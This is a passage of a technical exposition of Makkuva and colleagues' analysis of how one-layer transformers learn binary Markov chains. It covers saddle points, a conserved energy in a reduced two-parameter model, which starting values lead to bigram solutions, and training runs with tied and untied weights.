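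Makkuva and colleagues show that the curvature is positive when only the bias moves, and that it is not positive in every direction, because moving $\mathbf{e}$ alone gives zero. A zero does not yet prove that the loss falls anywhere. A slightly different direction settles the matter. Move $\mathbf{e}$ along some vector $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ along $-s\mathbf{v}$ with a small $s>0$, and let the bias compensate for the average position vector. The curvature is then

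$$\pi_0\pi_1\big[s^2\,\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{C}\mathbf{v}-2s\,(p+q-1)\|\mathbf{v}\|^2\big].$$

For small enough $s$, the negative term dominates whatever the position vectors are, which confirms the saddle of Theorem 4. That theorem covers only switching factors above 1, but reversing the sign of $s$ gives the same conclusion for $p+q<1$. The untied unigram solution with $\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{e}=0$ is therefore a saddle for every chain except those with $p+q=1$, for which it is the best possible predictor.

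The paper does not calculate how fast training leaves the saddle, but for zero position vectors the rate follows directly from the approximate loss. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d\mathbf{a}}{dt}=-\kappa\,\mathbf{e},\qquad \frac{d\mathbf{e}}{dt}=-\kappa\,\mathbf{a}.$$

As in the toy example, $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{e}$ grows exponentially while $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{e}$ shrinks, here at the rate $\kappa$. For $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$,

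$$\kappa=0.615\times0.385\times0.3\approx0.071 .$$

The difference between the two vectors thus grows by about 7 per cent per unit of gradient-flow time. If its length starts at 0.001, it takes about 65 units to reach 0.1. By then the loss has fallen by only about 0.0002 of a possible 0.047 nats, so a training curve would still look flat at the unigram loss.

These times do not translate directly into training steps. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 would take 6,500 steps to cover 65 units of time, but Makkuva and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient and can move much faster where gradients are small.

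Position vectors that vary slow the escape down. Suppose they average to zero and have variance $c$ in every direction. The growth rate is then the size of the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian:

$$\frac{\pi_0\pi_1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{c^2+4(p+q-1)^2}-c\Big).$$

At $c=0$ this equals the 0.071 found above. At $c=1$ it drops to about 0.020, and the same growth takes more than three times as long. As before, this is because the output vector picks up fluctuations from the positions, so $\mathbf{a}$ has to stay small relative to $\mathbf{e}$ during the escape.

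Tying doubles the speed of escape from the unigram solution when $p+q<1$, although it blocks escape when $p+q>1$. For example, with $p=0.2$, $q=0.3$ and again zero position vectors, the sum $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{e}$ of the untied vectors grows at a rate of 0.12. A tied $\mathbf{e}$ grows at 0.24 because it receives the gradient from both of its roles.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems classify particular points and do not list all the critical points. Makkuva and colleagues point out that other global minima may exist, and that bad local minima are possible for $p+q<1$ even though their training runs did not end in one. Similarly, Theorem 4 shows that one local minimum becomes a saddle in the untied model, but it does not rule out other local minima there, perhaps at points where attention or the feed-forward layer is active.

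The existence of a local minimum also doesn't determine how often training ends there, which depends on the size of the region from which gradient descent flows to it and on where the starting values fall. In *Local to Global*, Makkuva and colleagues prove that training can converge to either kind of minimum, depending on the initial values and the chain.

With finite data, the exact unigram point is no longer critical. The proof that the gradient vanishes at $\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{e}=0$ uses the fact that a 1 has the same probability at every position. In a finite sample, the share of 1s differs a little between positions, and a model with distinct position vectors can lower its training loss by fitting those differences. With plenty of data and $p+q$ clearly above 1, there is still a local minimum nearby with almost the same predictions, because the loss curves upward in the bias and the tied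 vector.

Sampling error matters more when $p+q$ is close to 1. For a chain with roughly equal shares of 0s and 1s and $p+q = 1.01$, the covariance of neighbouring symbols is about $-0.0025$. Its estimate from 10,000 symbols has a standard error of about the same size, so the sample covariance is positive in roughly one sample in six. If a tied model were trained repeatedly on a sample with positive covariance, its loss on that sample would fall as $\mathbf{e}$ grows, although the population loss rises.

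## Proofs about a reduced model: how initial values decide the outcome

In *Local to Global*, Makkuva and colleagues study how the tied model's starting values determine where training ends. They reduce the model to two parameters and work out exactly which starting values of those parameters lead to a bigram solution.

### Two numbers in place of thousands of weights

A tied one-layer model with vectors of length $d=4$, 16 hidden units and sequences of 1,024 symbols has 4,277 parameters. Trained models use little of this freedom. Their weight matrices come out close to rank one, meaning that each is nearly the product of a single column and a single row, and the embeddings point along the same direction. Makkuva and colleagues build this pattern into the model. They take a unit vector $\boldsymbol\alpha$ whose entries are all $\pm1/\sqrt d$ and set

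$$\mathbf{e}=e\,\boldsymbol\alpha,\qquad \mathbf{p}_n=-\tfrac{e}{2}\,\boldsymbol\alpha,\qquad \mathbf{W}_1=\frac{|w|}{\sqrt d}\,\mathbf{1}\boldsymbol\alpha^\top,\qquad \mathbf{W}_2=\frac{w}{\sqrt d}\,\boldsymbol\alpha\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

Here $e$ is the embedding scalar, $w$ is the feed-forward scalar, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector with $4d$ entries, one for each hidden unit. Attention is switched off for now. When $w$ is positive, $\mathbf{W}_2$ is the transpose of $\mathbf{W}_1$, as in networks trained on chains with $p+q<1$. When $w$ is negative, $\mathbf{W}_2$ is minus the transpose, a form taken from the hand-built bigram solution for $p+q>1$ rather than from trained weights.

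To find the score, take $e>0$. The input to the feed-forward layer is $+\tfrac e2\boldsymbol\alpha$ after a 1 and $-\tfrac e2\boldsymbol\alpha$ after a 0, so the layer acts only after a 1, as in the hand-built solution. Each hidden unit then receives $|w|e/(2\sqrt d)$, and $\mathbf{W}_2$ adds up the $4d$ contributions:

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt d}\cdot 4d\cdot\frac{|w|\,e}{2\sqrt d}=2w|w|\,e .$$

The output layer multiplies by $e$ once more, because the weights are tied. The score is therefore $b-\tfrac{e^2}{2}$ after a 0 and $b+\tfrac{e^2}{2}+2w|w|e^2$ after a 1, and the difference is

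$$\Delta=e^2\,(1+2w|w|).$$

(For negative $e$ the feed-forward layer acts after 0s instead. The difference is the same, and the bias absorbs the rest.)

In the bracket, 1 is the direct path's contribution and $2w|w|$ is the feed-forward layer's. The product $w|w|$ is $w^2$ with the sign of $w$, so it equals 0.25 at $w=0.5$ and $-0.25$ at $w=-0.5$. The feed-forward contribution is negative and larger in magnitude than the direct path's only when $w$ is below $-1/\sqrt2\approx-0.707$.

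Makkuva and colleagues also remove the bias $b$ as a free parameter. For any $e$ and $w$, the loss is convex in $b$, and they give the best value in closed form, which the reduced loss always uses. In training, this roughly means giving the bias extra steps at each stage, and they report that one extra step is usually enough.

### A curve and a line of critical points

The loss now depends on $e$ and $w$ only through $\Delta$, so we can write it as $F(\Delta)$. The log loss is convex in the scores, and minimising over the bias preserves convexity, so $F$ is convex. Its only minimum is at the required score difference, $\Delta^\star=\ln\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{pq}$. At $\Delta=0$ the model ignores its input, so $F(0)=H(\pi)$. The slope there is $\kappa=\pi_0\pi_1(p+q-1)$, the same constant that sets the speed of escape in the untied model. By the chain rule,

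$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}=F'(\Delta)\cdot 2e\,(1+2w|w|),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=F'(\Delta)\cdot 4e^2|w| .$$

Both derivatives vanish if $e=0$ or if $F'(\Delta)=0$, which happens along the curve $e^2(1+2w|w|)=\Delta^\star$. There are no other cases, because if neither condition holds, the second derivative vanishes only at $w=0$, where the bracket in the first equals 1 and the first derivative is therefore nonzero.

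The curve consists of bigram solutions. For $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$, $\Delta^\star$ is $-1.39$, so the whole curve lies in the region $w<-1/\sqrt2$. It includes the points $w=-1$ with $e=\pm1.18$. For $p=0.2$ and $q=0.3$, $\Delta^\star$ is $2.23$ and the curve lies in $w>-1/\sqrt2$. In this case the feed-forward layer is unnecessary, since $w=0$ with $e=\pm1.49$ is a solution.

On the line $e=0$ the model outputs $\pi_1$ whatever the input. Close to this line, $L\approx H(\pi)+\kappa\,e^2(1+2w|w|)$, so the type of critical point depends on the sign of $\kappa(1+2w|w|)$. If the sign is positive, any small move leaves the loss level or raises it. If it is negative, any small move leaves the loss level or lowers it. At $w=-1/\sqrt2$ the bracket changes sign, so the loss rises on one side and falls on the other. Makkuva and colleagues obtain the same list by way of the Hessian:

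| Critical points | $p+q>1$ | $p+q<1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Curve $\Delta=\Delta^\star$ | Global minima | Global minima |
| $e=0$ and $w>-1/\sqrt2$ | Local minima | Local maxima |
| $e=0$ and $w=-1/\sqrt2$ | Saddle | Saddle |
| $e=0$ and $w<-1/\sqrt2$ | Local maxima | Local minima |

The local maxima exist only because the bias always takes its best value. If $b$ is a separate parameter, moving it away from that value raises the loss, so these points are saddles, as Makkuva and colleagues show.

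*Attention with Markov* had left open whether local minima exist for $p+q<1$, the last entry in the table. Makkuva and colleagues now think their earlier training runs did not end at such minima because of the starting values they chose.

### A conserved energy

Under gradient flow, $e$ and $w$ change at the rates

$$\frac{de}{dt}=-2F'(\Delta)\,e\,(1+2w|w|),\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=-4F'(\Delta)\,e^2|w| .$$

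The chain's probabilities enter only through the common factor $F'(\Delta)$. This factor determines how fast the point moves and in which of the two directions, but dividing one equation by the other removes it:

$$2e\,\frac{de}{dt}=\Big(\frac{1}{|w|}+2w\Big)\frac{dw}{dt}.$$

The left side is the rate of change of $e^2$. The right side is the rate of change of $\mathrm{sign}(w)\ln|w|+w^2$, because the derivative of $\mathrm{sign}(w)\ln|w|$ is $1/|w|$ on both sides of zero. The difference of the two is therefore constant along every path. Makkuva and colleagues call it the energy:

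$$\mathcal{E}(e,w)=e^2-w^2-\mathrm{sign}(w)\ln|w| .$$

Each starting point has an energy, a quantity unrelated to the loss. The energy stays fixed during the flow while the loss keeps falling, so the flow can only move along the curve of points with the same energy. These curves are the same for every chain, and the values of $p$ and $q$ decide only which way the flow runs along a curve and where it stops.

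The energy is undefined on the line $w=0$, where the logarithm diverges. No path crosses this line, because the flow equation makes the speed of $w$ proportional to $|w|$, so $w$ can approach zero but cannot change sign. A path that starts on the line stays on it.

Makkuva and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to a critical point from every starting point. They show that each path stays bounded and then apply Łojasiewicz's theorem that a bounded gradient-flow path of an analytic function converges to a single point. The endpoint is where the energy curve meets the set of critical points.

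### Which starts reach a bigram solution

Suppose $p+q>1$ and the model starts with $\Delta>\Delta^\star$, as it does near the origin. Then $F'(\Delta)$ is positive and $w$ falls. The size of $e$ shrinks while $w$ is above $-1/\sqrt2$ and grows once $w$ is below it. If $w$ starts between $-1/\sqrt2$ and 0, the outcome therefore depends on whether $w$ passes $-1/\sqrt2$ before $e$ reaches zero.

The energy settles this. At the saddle $(0,-1/\sqrt2)$ it equals

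$$\mathcal{E}_{\rm sad}=-\frac{1+\ln2}{2}\approx-0.847 .$$

A path that reaches $w=-1/\sqrt2$ has $e^2=\mathcal{E}-\mathcal{E}_{\rm sad}$ there, which is possible only if its energy is at least $\mathcal{E}_{\rm sad}$. In terms of the starting values, the condition for getting past is

$$|e|>g(w),\qquad g(w)=\sqrt{w^2-\ln|w|+\mathcal{E}_{\rm sad}} .$$

A start with positive $w$ can never get past, because $w$ would have to cross zero. For $p+q<1$ the flow near the origin runs the other way. There $w$ rises, and $e$ grows as long as $w$ is above $-1/\sqrt2$, so the starts at risk are those with $w<-1/\sqrt2$. Makkuva and colleagues give the complete division of the plane in two theorems:

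| Flow ends at | Starts for $p+q>1$ | Starts for $p+q<1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Local minimum | All $w\ge0$; also $-1/\sqrt2<w<0$ with $e$ between $-g(w)$ and $g(w)$ | $w<-1/\sqrt2$ with $e$ between $-g(w)$ and $g(w)$ |
| Saddle | $-1/\sqrt2\le w<0$ with $e=\pm g(w)$ | $w\le-1/\sqrt2$ with $e=\pm g(w)$ |
| Local maximum | $e=0$ and $w<-1/\sqrt2$ | $e=0$ and $w>-1/\sqrt2$ |
| Global minimum | All other starts | All other starts |

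Gaussian starting values with a small standard deviation $\sigma$ almost always work for $p+q<1$, since they have $w>-1/\sqrt2$ and $e\neq0$. For $p+q>1$ they almost always fail, because $e$ would have to exceed a threshold that goes to infinity as $w$ approaches zero. At $w=-0.02$, the threshold is 1.75.

The boundary $e=\pm g(w)$ between successful and failed starts is closest to the origin at $w=-\tfrac12$ and $e=\pm0.31$, a distance of $\sqrt{(\ln2)/2}\approx0.59$. When $p+q>1$, every start inside that radius ends at a local minimum. A start drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian falls outside it with probability $2^{-1/(4\sigma^2)}$, so this is an upper limit on the chance of success. The limit is about 6 per cent for $\sigma=0.25$ and $2^{-625}$ for $\sigma=0.02$.

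In practice the switching factor of the data may be unknown. Makkuva and colleagues point out that initial values with $w<0$ and $|e|>g(w)$ work in both cases. For $w<0$, the second condition means that the energy is above $\mathcal{E}_{\rm sad}$. At $w=-1/\sqrt2$, $g(w)$ is zero, so any nonzero $e$ is enough in principle, but a tiny $e$ is a poor choice because the flow then starts next to the saddle. Expanding the flow equations around the saddle gives an escape time of about $\pi/(8|\kappa|e)$, which is about 280 units of time for $p=0.5$, $q=0.8$ and $e=0.02$.

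### Individual paths

Take the chain with $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$ and start at $(e,w)=(0.02,0.02)$. The two squares cancel in the energy, which leaves $-\ln0.02=3.912$. Since $w$ is positive, the path must end on the line $e=0$, where the energy equation becomes

$$w^2+\ln w=-3.912 .$$

The solution is $w=0.01999$, a change of only 0.04 per cent. The embedding has vanished, and the loss is 0.666, the unigram value. Near the line, $e$ shrinks at the rate $2\kappa\approx0.142$, so it halves about every five units of time.

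From $(0.5,-1)$ the outcome is different. The energy is $0.25-1+\ln1=-0.75$, which is above $\mathcal{E}_{\rm sad}$, and $w$ is already below $-1/\sqrt2$. The initial score difference is $-0.25$, which has the right sign but is too small, and the initial loss is 0.650. From there $w$ falls and $e$ grows until the path meets the curve of global minima. The endpoint solves

$$e^2-w^2+\ln|w|=-0.75,\qquad e^2(1-2w^2)=-1.386 .$$

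Substituting the first equation into the second leaves an equation for $w^2$ alone, with the solution $w^2=1.612$. This gives $w=-1.270$ and $e=0.789$. The best bias at that point is 0.312, so the score is $0.312-0.312=0$ after a 0 and $-1.386$ after a 1, as the chain requires.

The same procedure works for any other start:

| Chain | Start $(e,w)$ | Energy | End $(e,w)$ | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
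| $p=0.5,\ q=0.8$ | (0.02, 0.02) | 3.912 | (0, 0.020) | 0.666 |
| $p=0.5,\ q=0.8$ | (0.30, −0.5) | −0.853 | (0, −0.65) | 0.666 |
| $p=0.5,\ q=0.8$ | (0.32, −0.5) | −0.841 | (0.76, −1.30) | 0.619 |
| $p=0.5,\ q=0.8$ | (0.5, −1) | −0.750 | (0.79, −1.27) | 0.619 |
| $p=0.2,\ q=0.3$ | (0.02, 0.02) | 3.912 | (1.46, 0.16) | 0.545 |
| $p=0.2,\ q=0.3$ | (0.5, −1) | −0.750 | (1.50, −0.05) | 0.545 |

The starts $(0.30,-0.5)$ and $(0.32,-0.5)$ lie on opposite sides of the boundary, which is at $e=0.311$ for $w=-0.5$, so they end at different kinds of solution. The last row shows a start from the common region on a chain with $p+q<1$. There $w$ rises from $-1$, and $e$ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.31 as the path passes the saddle, then grows to 1.50.

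Makkuva and colleagues later try a similar-looking initialization on the full model, with every entry of $\mathbf{e}$ equal to 0.5 and the entries of the two feed-forward matrices equal to 1 and $-1$. If we ignore the position vectors, these values correspond for $d=4$ to the point $(e,w)=(1,-4)$, not $(0.5,-1)$. The point $(1,-4)$ leads to a bigram solution for $p+q>1$ but lies outside the common region, since $g(-4)\approx3.71$.

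### Adding an attention scalar

To bring attention back, Makkuva and colleagues add a third number $a$, which combines the strengths of the query, key and value matrices. (It is unrelated to the output vector $\mathbf{a}$.) They also replace softmax attention by linear attention, in which the weight on position $i$ is simply proportional to the inner product of query and key:

$$\mathrm{att}_{n,i}\;\propto\;\frac{e^2}{n}\Big(x_n-\tfrac12\Big)\Big(x_i-\tfrac12\Big).$$

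Theorists often make this simplification, but here it changes what attention can do. The layer multiplies each weight by a value that again contains $x_i-\tfrac12$, and the square of $x_i-\tfrac12$ is $\tfrac14$ whether $x_i$ is 0 or 1. The sum over earlier positions therefore no longer depends on the earlier symbols. All that remains of attention is a factor $1+ae^2$ on the current symbol's vector, which gives the score difference

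$$\Delta=e^2(1+ae^2)(1+2w|w|).$$

Softmax attention would mix in a weighted average of past symbols, which could add noise to the predictions, but the three-parameter model cannot represent this effect. The model has a second way to reverse the direct path, since $1+ae^2$ is negative when $a$ is below $-1/e^2$. For example, with $w=0$, $e=1$ and $a=-2.386$, the model is a bigram solution for $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$ without using the feed-forward layer.

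Theorem 3 of the paper states that gradient flow converges to a critical point from every start $(e,w,a)$, and that for $w\neq0$ it conserves

$$\mathcal{E}(e,w,a)=e^2-w^2-\mathrm{sign}(w)\ln|w|-2a^2 .$$

If $w=0$ at the start, it remains zero. The theorem does not specify which regions of starting values lead to which endpoints. In two dimensions, a conserved quantity confines the flow to a curve from which we can find the endpoint. In three dimensions, it confines the flow only to a surface, which can contain many endpoints. Makkuva and colleagues call deriving the regions technically challenging and leave it open.

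Besides the points with $e=0$ and the global minima, the paper's list of critical points contains points with $w=-1/\sqrt2$ and $a=-1/e^2$, where both brackets in $\Delta$ are zero. The paper leaves these unclassified because the Hessian with a free bias does not exist there. But the term that causes this is the same after a 0 and after a 1, so the best bias absorbs it and the loss is again $F(\Delta)$. Near such a point the two brackets can change sign independently, so $\Delta$ takes both positive and negative values. The loss therefore rises in some directions and falls in others, so these points are saddles.

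For small initial values with $p+q>1$, the paper offers a conjecture and an informal argument that, when all the parameters are small, their products are negligible and $e$ decays exponentially towards a local minimum. A few bounds turn this into a proof for the three-parameter model. As long as $|e|$, $|w|$ and $|a|$ are at most $\tfrac12$, both brackets in $\Delta$ are positive, so $F'(\Delta)\ge\kappa$ and $e^2$ shrinks at a rate of at least $1.5\kappa$. Dividing the flow equations by one another shows that $\ln|w|$ changes by at most $2.4\,e_0^2$ in total and $a$ by at most $e_0^4/6$, where $e_0$ is the initial value of $e$. If $e$, $w$ and $a$ all start below 0.1 in absolute value, they stay in the region where these bounds hold. The flow then ends at a local minimum with $e=0$ and with $w$ and $a$ almost unchanged.

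### Testing the reduction against the full model

Makkuva and colleagues restrict the model to rank-one weights "without loss of generality". Their evidence is that weights which start at rank one stay close to rank one during training. Even if they do, a local minimum on the restricted surface need not be a local minimum of the full model, because the loss may decrease in a direction that leaves the surface. For example, the toy loss $ae$ has a minimum at the origin along the line $a=e$, but that point is a saddle in the plane.

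The local minima for $p+q<1$ fail this test. The following calculation is not in the paper. Take one of these points, with $e=0$, $w<-1/\sqrt2$ and $b=\ln(p/q)$, and regard it as a point of the full tied model. If $d$ is at least 2, there is a unit vector $\mathbf{v}$ at right angles to $\boldsymbol\alpha$. Set $\mathbf{e}=\varepsilon\mathbf{v}$ for a small $\varepsilon$ and keep the position vectors at $-\tfrac12\mathbf{e}$. Every row of $\mathbf{W}_1$ is a multiple of $\boldsymbol\alpha$, so $\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{y}_n=0$, and the feed-forward layer contributes nothing however large $w$ is. Only the direct path remains:

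$$\Delta=\varepsilon^2,\qquad L\approx H(\pi)-\pi_0\pi_1(1-p-q)\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

The loss falls, just as it does near the origin. Since it rises when the bias moves, the point is a saddle. (With $d=1$ there is no perpendicular direction. In that case we can hold the position vectors at zero and set $\mathbf{e}=-\varepsilon\boldsymbol\alpha$. All inputs to the ReLU are then negative or zero, and the loss falls by the same amount.)

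Some of the local minima for $p+q>1$ also disappear. If the position vectors stay at zero and $\mathbf{e}=\varepsilon\boldsymbol\alpha$, the feed-forward layer receives the whole embedding after a 1, instead of half of it, and the score difference becomes $\varepsilon^2(1+4w|w|)$. This is negative for every $w$ below $-\tfrac12$, and for $p+q>1$ a negative difference lowers the loss. The endpoint $(0,-0.65)$ in the table of paths is therefore a saddle in the full model.

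The minima with $w>-\tfrac12$ are genuine. For $w$ between $-\tfrac12$ and 0, the product $\|\mathbf{W}_1\|\,\|\mathbf{W}_2\|$ equals $4w^2$, which is less than 1, so the bound from the full-model proof applies. For $w\ge0$, the feed-forward layer can only add to the direct path's effect, because $\mathbf{W}_2$ is the transpose of $\mathbf{W}_1$. Both conclusions still hold after small changes to the weights.

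| $w$, with $e=0$ | $p+q>1$: reduced model | $p+q>1$: full model | $p+q<1$: reduced model | $p+q<1$: full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above −0.5 | Minimum | Minimum | Maximum | Saddle |
| −0.707 to −0.5 | Minimum | Saddle | Maximum | Saddle |
| Below −0.707 | Maximum | Saddle | Minimum | Saddle |

This suggests a different explanation of why training with $p+q<1$ did not end at the unigram solution. In the reduced model, small initial values happen to lie far from the local minima, but those minima do not exist in the full model. The full model can have other local minima for $p+q<1$, where the position vectors vary strongly from one position to the next. The reduced model excludes these by giving every position the same vector.

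The paths themselves do not carry over exactly either. On the reduced surface, each position vector has to follow $-\tfrac12\mathbf{e}$ as $\mathbf{e}$ changes. In the full model with attention off, each position vector affects only one of the $N$ terms in the loss. Writing $\mathbf{p}_n=-c_n\boldsymbol\alpha$, the full gradient flow at a point on the surface with positive $e$ gives

$$\frac{de}{dt}=-F'(\Delta)\,e\,(2+6w|w|),\qquad \frac{dc_n}{dt}=\frac{4}{N}F'(\Delta)\,e\,w|w| .$$

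With $N=1{,}024$ the position vectors barely move, so $c_n$ does not stay at $e/2$ and the flow leaves the surface. The balance between $e$ and $w$ also differs, because one unit of $w$ stands for a change in many matrix entries at once. The full flow initially moves $w$ eight times more slowly than the reduced equations do. The full model therefore does not conserve the energy $\mathcal{E}$, and $|e|=g(w)$ is not an exact boundary for it. AdamW follows different paths from both flows.

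Gradient flow in the full model also has conserved quantities. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) derives conservation laws for the building blocks of transformers, examines how well they hold under stochastic gradient descent, and shows that adding a skip connection to a block does not change its laws. In a ReLU layer, the squared length of a hidden unit's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights is known to stay constant. The reduced model sets this difference to zero for every unit, and the full flow would keep it at zero, which supports using a single number $w$ for both matrices.

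But random starting values do not satisfy this balance exactly. If a unit's incoming weight vector is longer than its outgoing one, the outgoing weights can pass through zero and change sign without violating the law. This removes the barrier at $w=0$, so it no longer follows that, when $p+q>1$, a start with positive $w$ must fail however large $e$ is.

Small initial values fail regardless of this barrier. In the reduced model, a small $e$ shrinks to zero before $w$ moves much. The same happens in the full model when the position vectors are small, and the gradient for the feed-forward weights shrinks along with $\mathbf{e}$.

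## Training runs of one-layer models on first-order chains

The proofs suggest that when the weights start small and random, a tied one-layer model should reach the bigram loss if $p+q<1$ and stay at the unigram loss if $p+q>1$, while an untied model should reach the bigram loss in both cases. *Attention with Markov*, by Makkuva and colleagues, checked this by training networks on the two example chains, $(p,q)=(0.2,0.3)$ and $(0.5,0.8)$, and examining the trained weights. *Local to Global*, also by Makkuva and colleagues, tracked the weight matrices during training and tested a new initialization.

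### Settings

The networks are one-layer versions of GPT-2. For the main runs, Makkuva and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 symbols and vectors of length $d=4$. They trained with AdamW for 8,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.001 that falls along a cosine curve. They searched over batch sizes of 16 and 50, sequence lengths from 512 to 2,048, vector lengths from 4 to 64, and one to eight attention heads, and they show results for the best combination. They repeated each experiment three or five times.

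These settings rule out some uninteresting explanations for a failure:

- *Too few steps.* AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step. Over 8,000 steps of a cosine schedule, a weight can travel a distance of about 4, and no entry in the hand-built bigram solution for $(0.5,0.8)$ is larger than 2.
- *Too little data.* A run with batches of 16 processes about 131 million symbols. Even a single batch gives the covariance of neighbouring symbols with a standard error of about 0.002, and the true value for $(0.5,0.8)$ is $-0.071$.
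- *Weight decay.* AdamW also pulls every weight towards zero, which could in principle produce a vanishing output vector. With a decay coefficient of 0.001, this pull removes less than 1 per cent of a weight over the whole run.

Makkuva and colleagues write that these experiments use the model without layer normalisation, but their list of parameters includes three layer-normalisation vectors. The proofs do not automatically cover a network with layer normalisation, because it would let a small embedding produce a large signal.

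### Tied and untied weights

| Chain | Weights | Start | Test loss settles at | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | Tied | Standard | 0.545 | Bigram |
| (0.2, 0.3) | Untied | Standard | 0.545 | Bigram |
| (0.5, 0.8) | Tied | Standard | 0.666 | Unigram |
| (0.5, 0.8) | Untied | Standard | 0.619 | Bigram |
| (0.5, 0.8) | Tied | Proposed | 0.619 | Bigram |

The first four rows come from *Attention with Markov* and the last from *Local to Global*. The losses are the theoretical values that the curves approach.

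Makkuva and colleagues also plot the predicted probability of a 1 at 100 positions where the current symbol is 0. On the chain $(0.2,0.3)$, the prediction is 0.2 at every position, whatever came earlier in the sequence. On $(0.5,0.8)$, the untied model correctly predicts 0.5, while the tied model predicts 0.385, the overall share of 1s. The tied model also predicts 0.385 when the current symbol is 1, although the true probability is 0.2.

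The two chains differ in the strength of the correlation between neighbours as well as its sign, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the switching factor. The possible gain over the unigram loss is almost three times as large for $(0.2,0.3)$. But the smaller gain does not by itself explain why the tied model fails on $(0.5,0.8)$, because the untied model learns the weaker pattern in that same chain with only four more parameters, in a model that has more than 4,000.

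### Inside the stuck model

In the tied model trained on $(0.5,0.8)$, the output vector $\mathbf{a}$ has length about 0.01, and the vector $\mathbf{z}_n$ that it multiplies has length about 4.0. Their inner product is therefore at most about 0.04 in magnitude. The bias is about $-0.4$, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the bias.

The exact unigram solution has a bias of $-0.47$. Rounding and the small inner product can account for the difference from $-0.4$. This difference would be too small to see on a loss curve anyway, because always outputting $\sigma(-0.4)=0.40$ instead of 0.385 raises the loss by only 0.0006 nats.

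Since the weights are tied, the embedding $\mathbf{e}$ also has length 0.01. The direct path then changes the score by $\|\mathbf{e}\|^2\approx0.0001$ when the current symbol switches from 0 to 1, while matching the chain requires a change of $-1.39$. Because the symbols contribute so little, almost all of $\mathbf{z}_n$ must come from the position vectors and what the feed-forward layer adds to them. This matches the family of local minima in the proof, in which the position vectors are free.

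The measurements show that training ended very close to a point of this family. The loss curve alone would be weaker evidence of this, because a model could also have the unigram loss for other reasons, for example if a large direct path and a large feed-forward contribution cancel.

### Inside a successful model

For the tied model on $(0.2,0.3)$, Makkuva and colleagues inspected the weights of five runs with $d=4$ and 16 hidden units. The attention layer has almost no effect. The vector it adds is about 1 per cent as long as the layer's total output $\mathbf{y}_n$, so nearly everything passes through the skip connection. The position vectors are approximately the same at every position, and the remaining weights follow a simple pattern:

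$$\mathbf{e}=e\,\mathbf{v},\qquad \mathbf{p}_n=c\,\mathbf{v},\qquad \mathbf{W}_1=w_1\,\mathbf{w}\mathbf{v}^\top,\qquad \mathbf{W}_2=\mathbf{W}_1^\top .$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ contain only the entries $+1$ and $-1$. Averaged over the five runs, $e=0.362$, $c=-0.154$, $w_1=0.326$ and the bias is $-0.123$. Five hidden units have a positive sign in $\mathbf{w}$ and respond only after a 1, while the other eleven respond only after a 0.

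These numbers are enough to compute the predictions by hand:

| | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, $4e(e\,x_n+c)$ | −0.223 | 0.301 |
| Feed-forward layer | −1.044 | 0.641 |
| Bias | −0.123 | −0.123 |
| Score | −1.390 | 0.819 |
| Predicted probability of a 1 | 0.199 | 0.694 |
| True probability | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The remaining error raises the loss by about 0.00004 nats. These five runs very probably used the plain architecture, without layer normalisation. The formula omits layer normalisation, so weights from networks trained with it would be unlikely to give the right probabilities.

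The table also shows that, in the trained networks, the direct path contributes only 0.52 to the learned score difference of 2.21, and the feed-forward layer contributes about three quarters of the difference. The direct path could produce the required difference of 2.23 alone, as it does in the proof's hand-built solution for $p+q<1$. The trained and hand-built solutions make the same predictions but are different points in the set of global minima.

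Makkuva and colleagues interpret the constant position vectors as a sign that the network has learned that the chain behaves the same way at every position. The vectors could also be constant for a simpler reason. In the binary notation, $\mathbf{p}_n$ includes $\mathbf{e}_0$, the embedding of the symbol 0, which is by definition the same at every position. If the purely positional part stayed near zero, the constant $-0.154\,\mathbf{v}$ is just $\mathbf{e}_0$, and the embedding of the symbol 1 is $0.208\,\mathbf{v}$. Training would then have pushed the two embeddings in opposite directions from near zero, which would also explain why $c$ is close to $-e/2$, the value built into the reduced model.

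### How the weights become rank one

In *Local to Global*, Makkuva and colleagues tracked the weights during training on the chain $(0.2,0.3)$ to see how the rank-one pattern behind the reduced model arises. They used sequences of 1,024 symbols, $d=8$ and batches of 16, drew the starting weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.001, and trained for 800 steps. The value matrix $\mathbf{W}_V$ and the first feed-forward matrix $\mathbf{W}_1$ start as unstructured noise and end approximately rank one, each with the direction of the embedding as one of its two factors. The entries of the embedding all have the same absolute value. The paper reports the same pattern for the other matrices and for all values of $p$ and $q$, but it shows the weights only for this chain.

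The paper's main text says these runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but its appendix lists AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001. The difference matters because plain gradient descent follows gradient flow much more closely than AdamW does. Two calculations that are not in the paper suggest that the optimizer was AdamW.

One clue is that training is faster than plain gradient descent would allow. Near the origin, gradient flow makes the tied embedding for this chain grow at a rate of 0.24 per unit of time. With a learning rate of 0.001, 800 steps of plain gradient descent cover 0.8 units of time, so the embedding grows by only about 21 per cent. To converge in 800 steps from an initial standard deviation of 0.001, plain gradient descent would need a learning rate around thirty times as large. AdamW can move each entry by several tenths in the same number of steps.

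The equal absolute values are the other clue. Without layer normalisation, we can rotate all the vectors of length $d$, together with the matrices that act on them, without changing any prediction. A Gaussian initialisation favours no direction, and neither does plain gradient descent, so the final embedding would be equally likely to point in any direction. Eight entries of the same size would then be very unlikely. AdamW, however, rescales the gradient of each entry separately. The entries start near zero and move up or down by about the same amount per step, so they tend to end up with similar absolute values. In the five runs with $d=4$, these values are similar even across different parameters, at 0.36 in $\mathbf{e}$ and 0.33 in $\mathbf{W}_1$.

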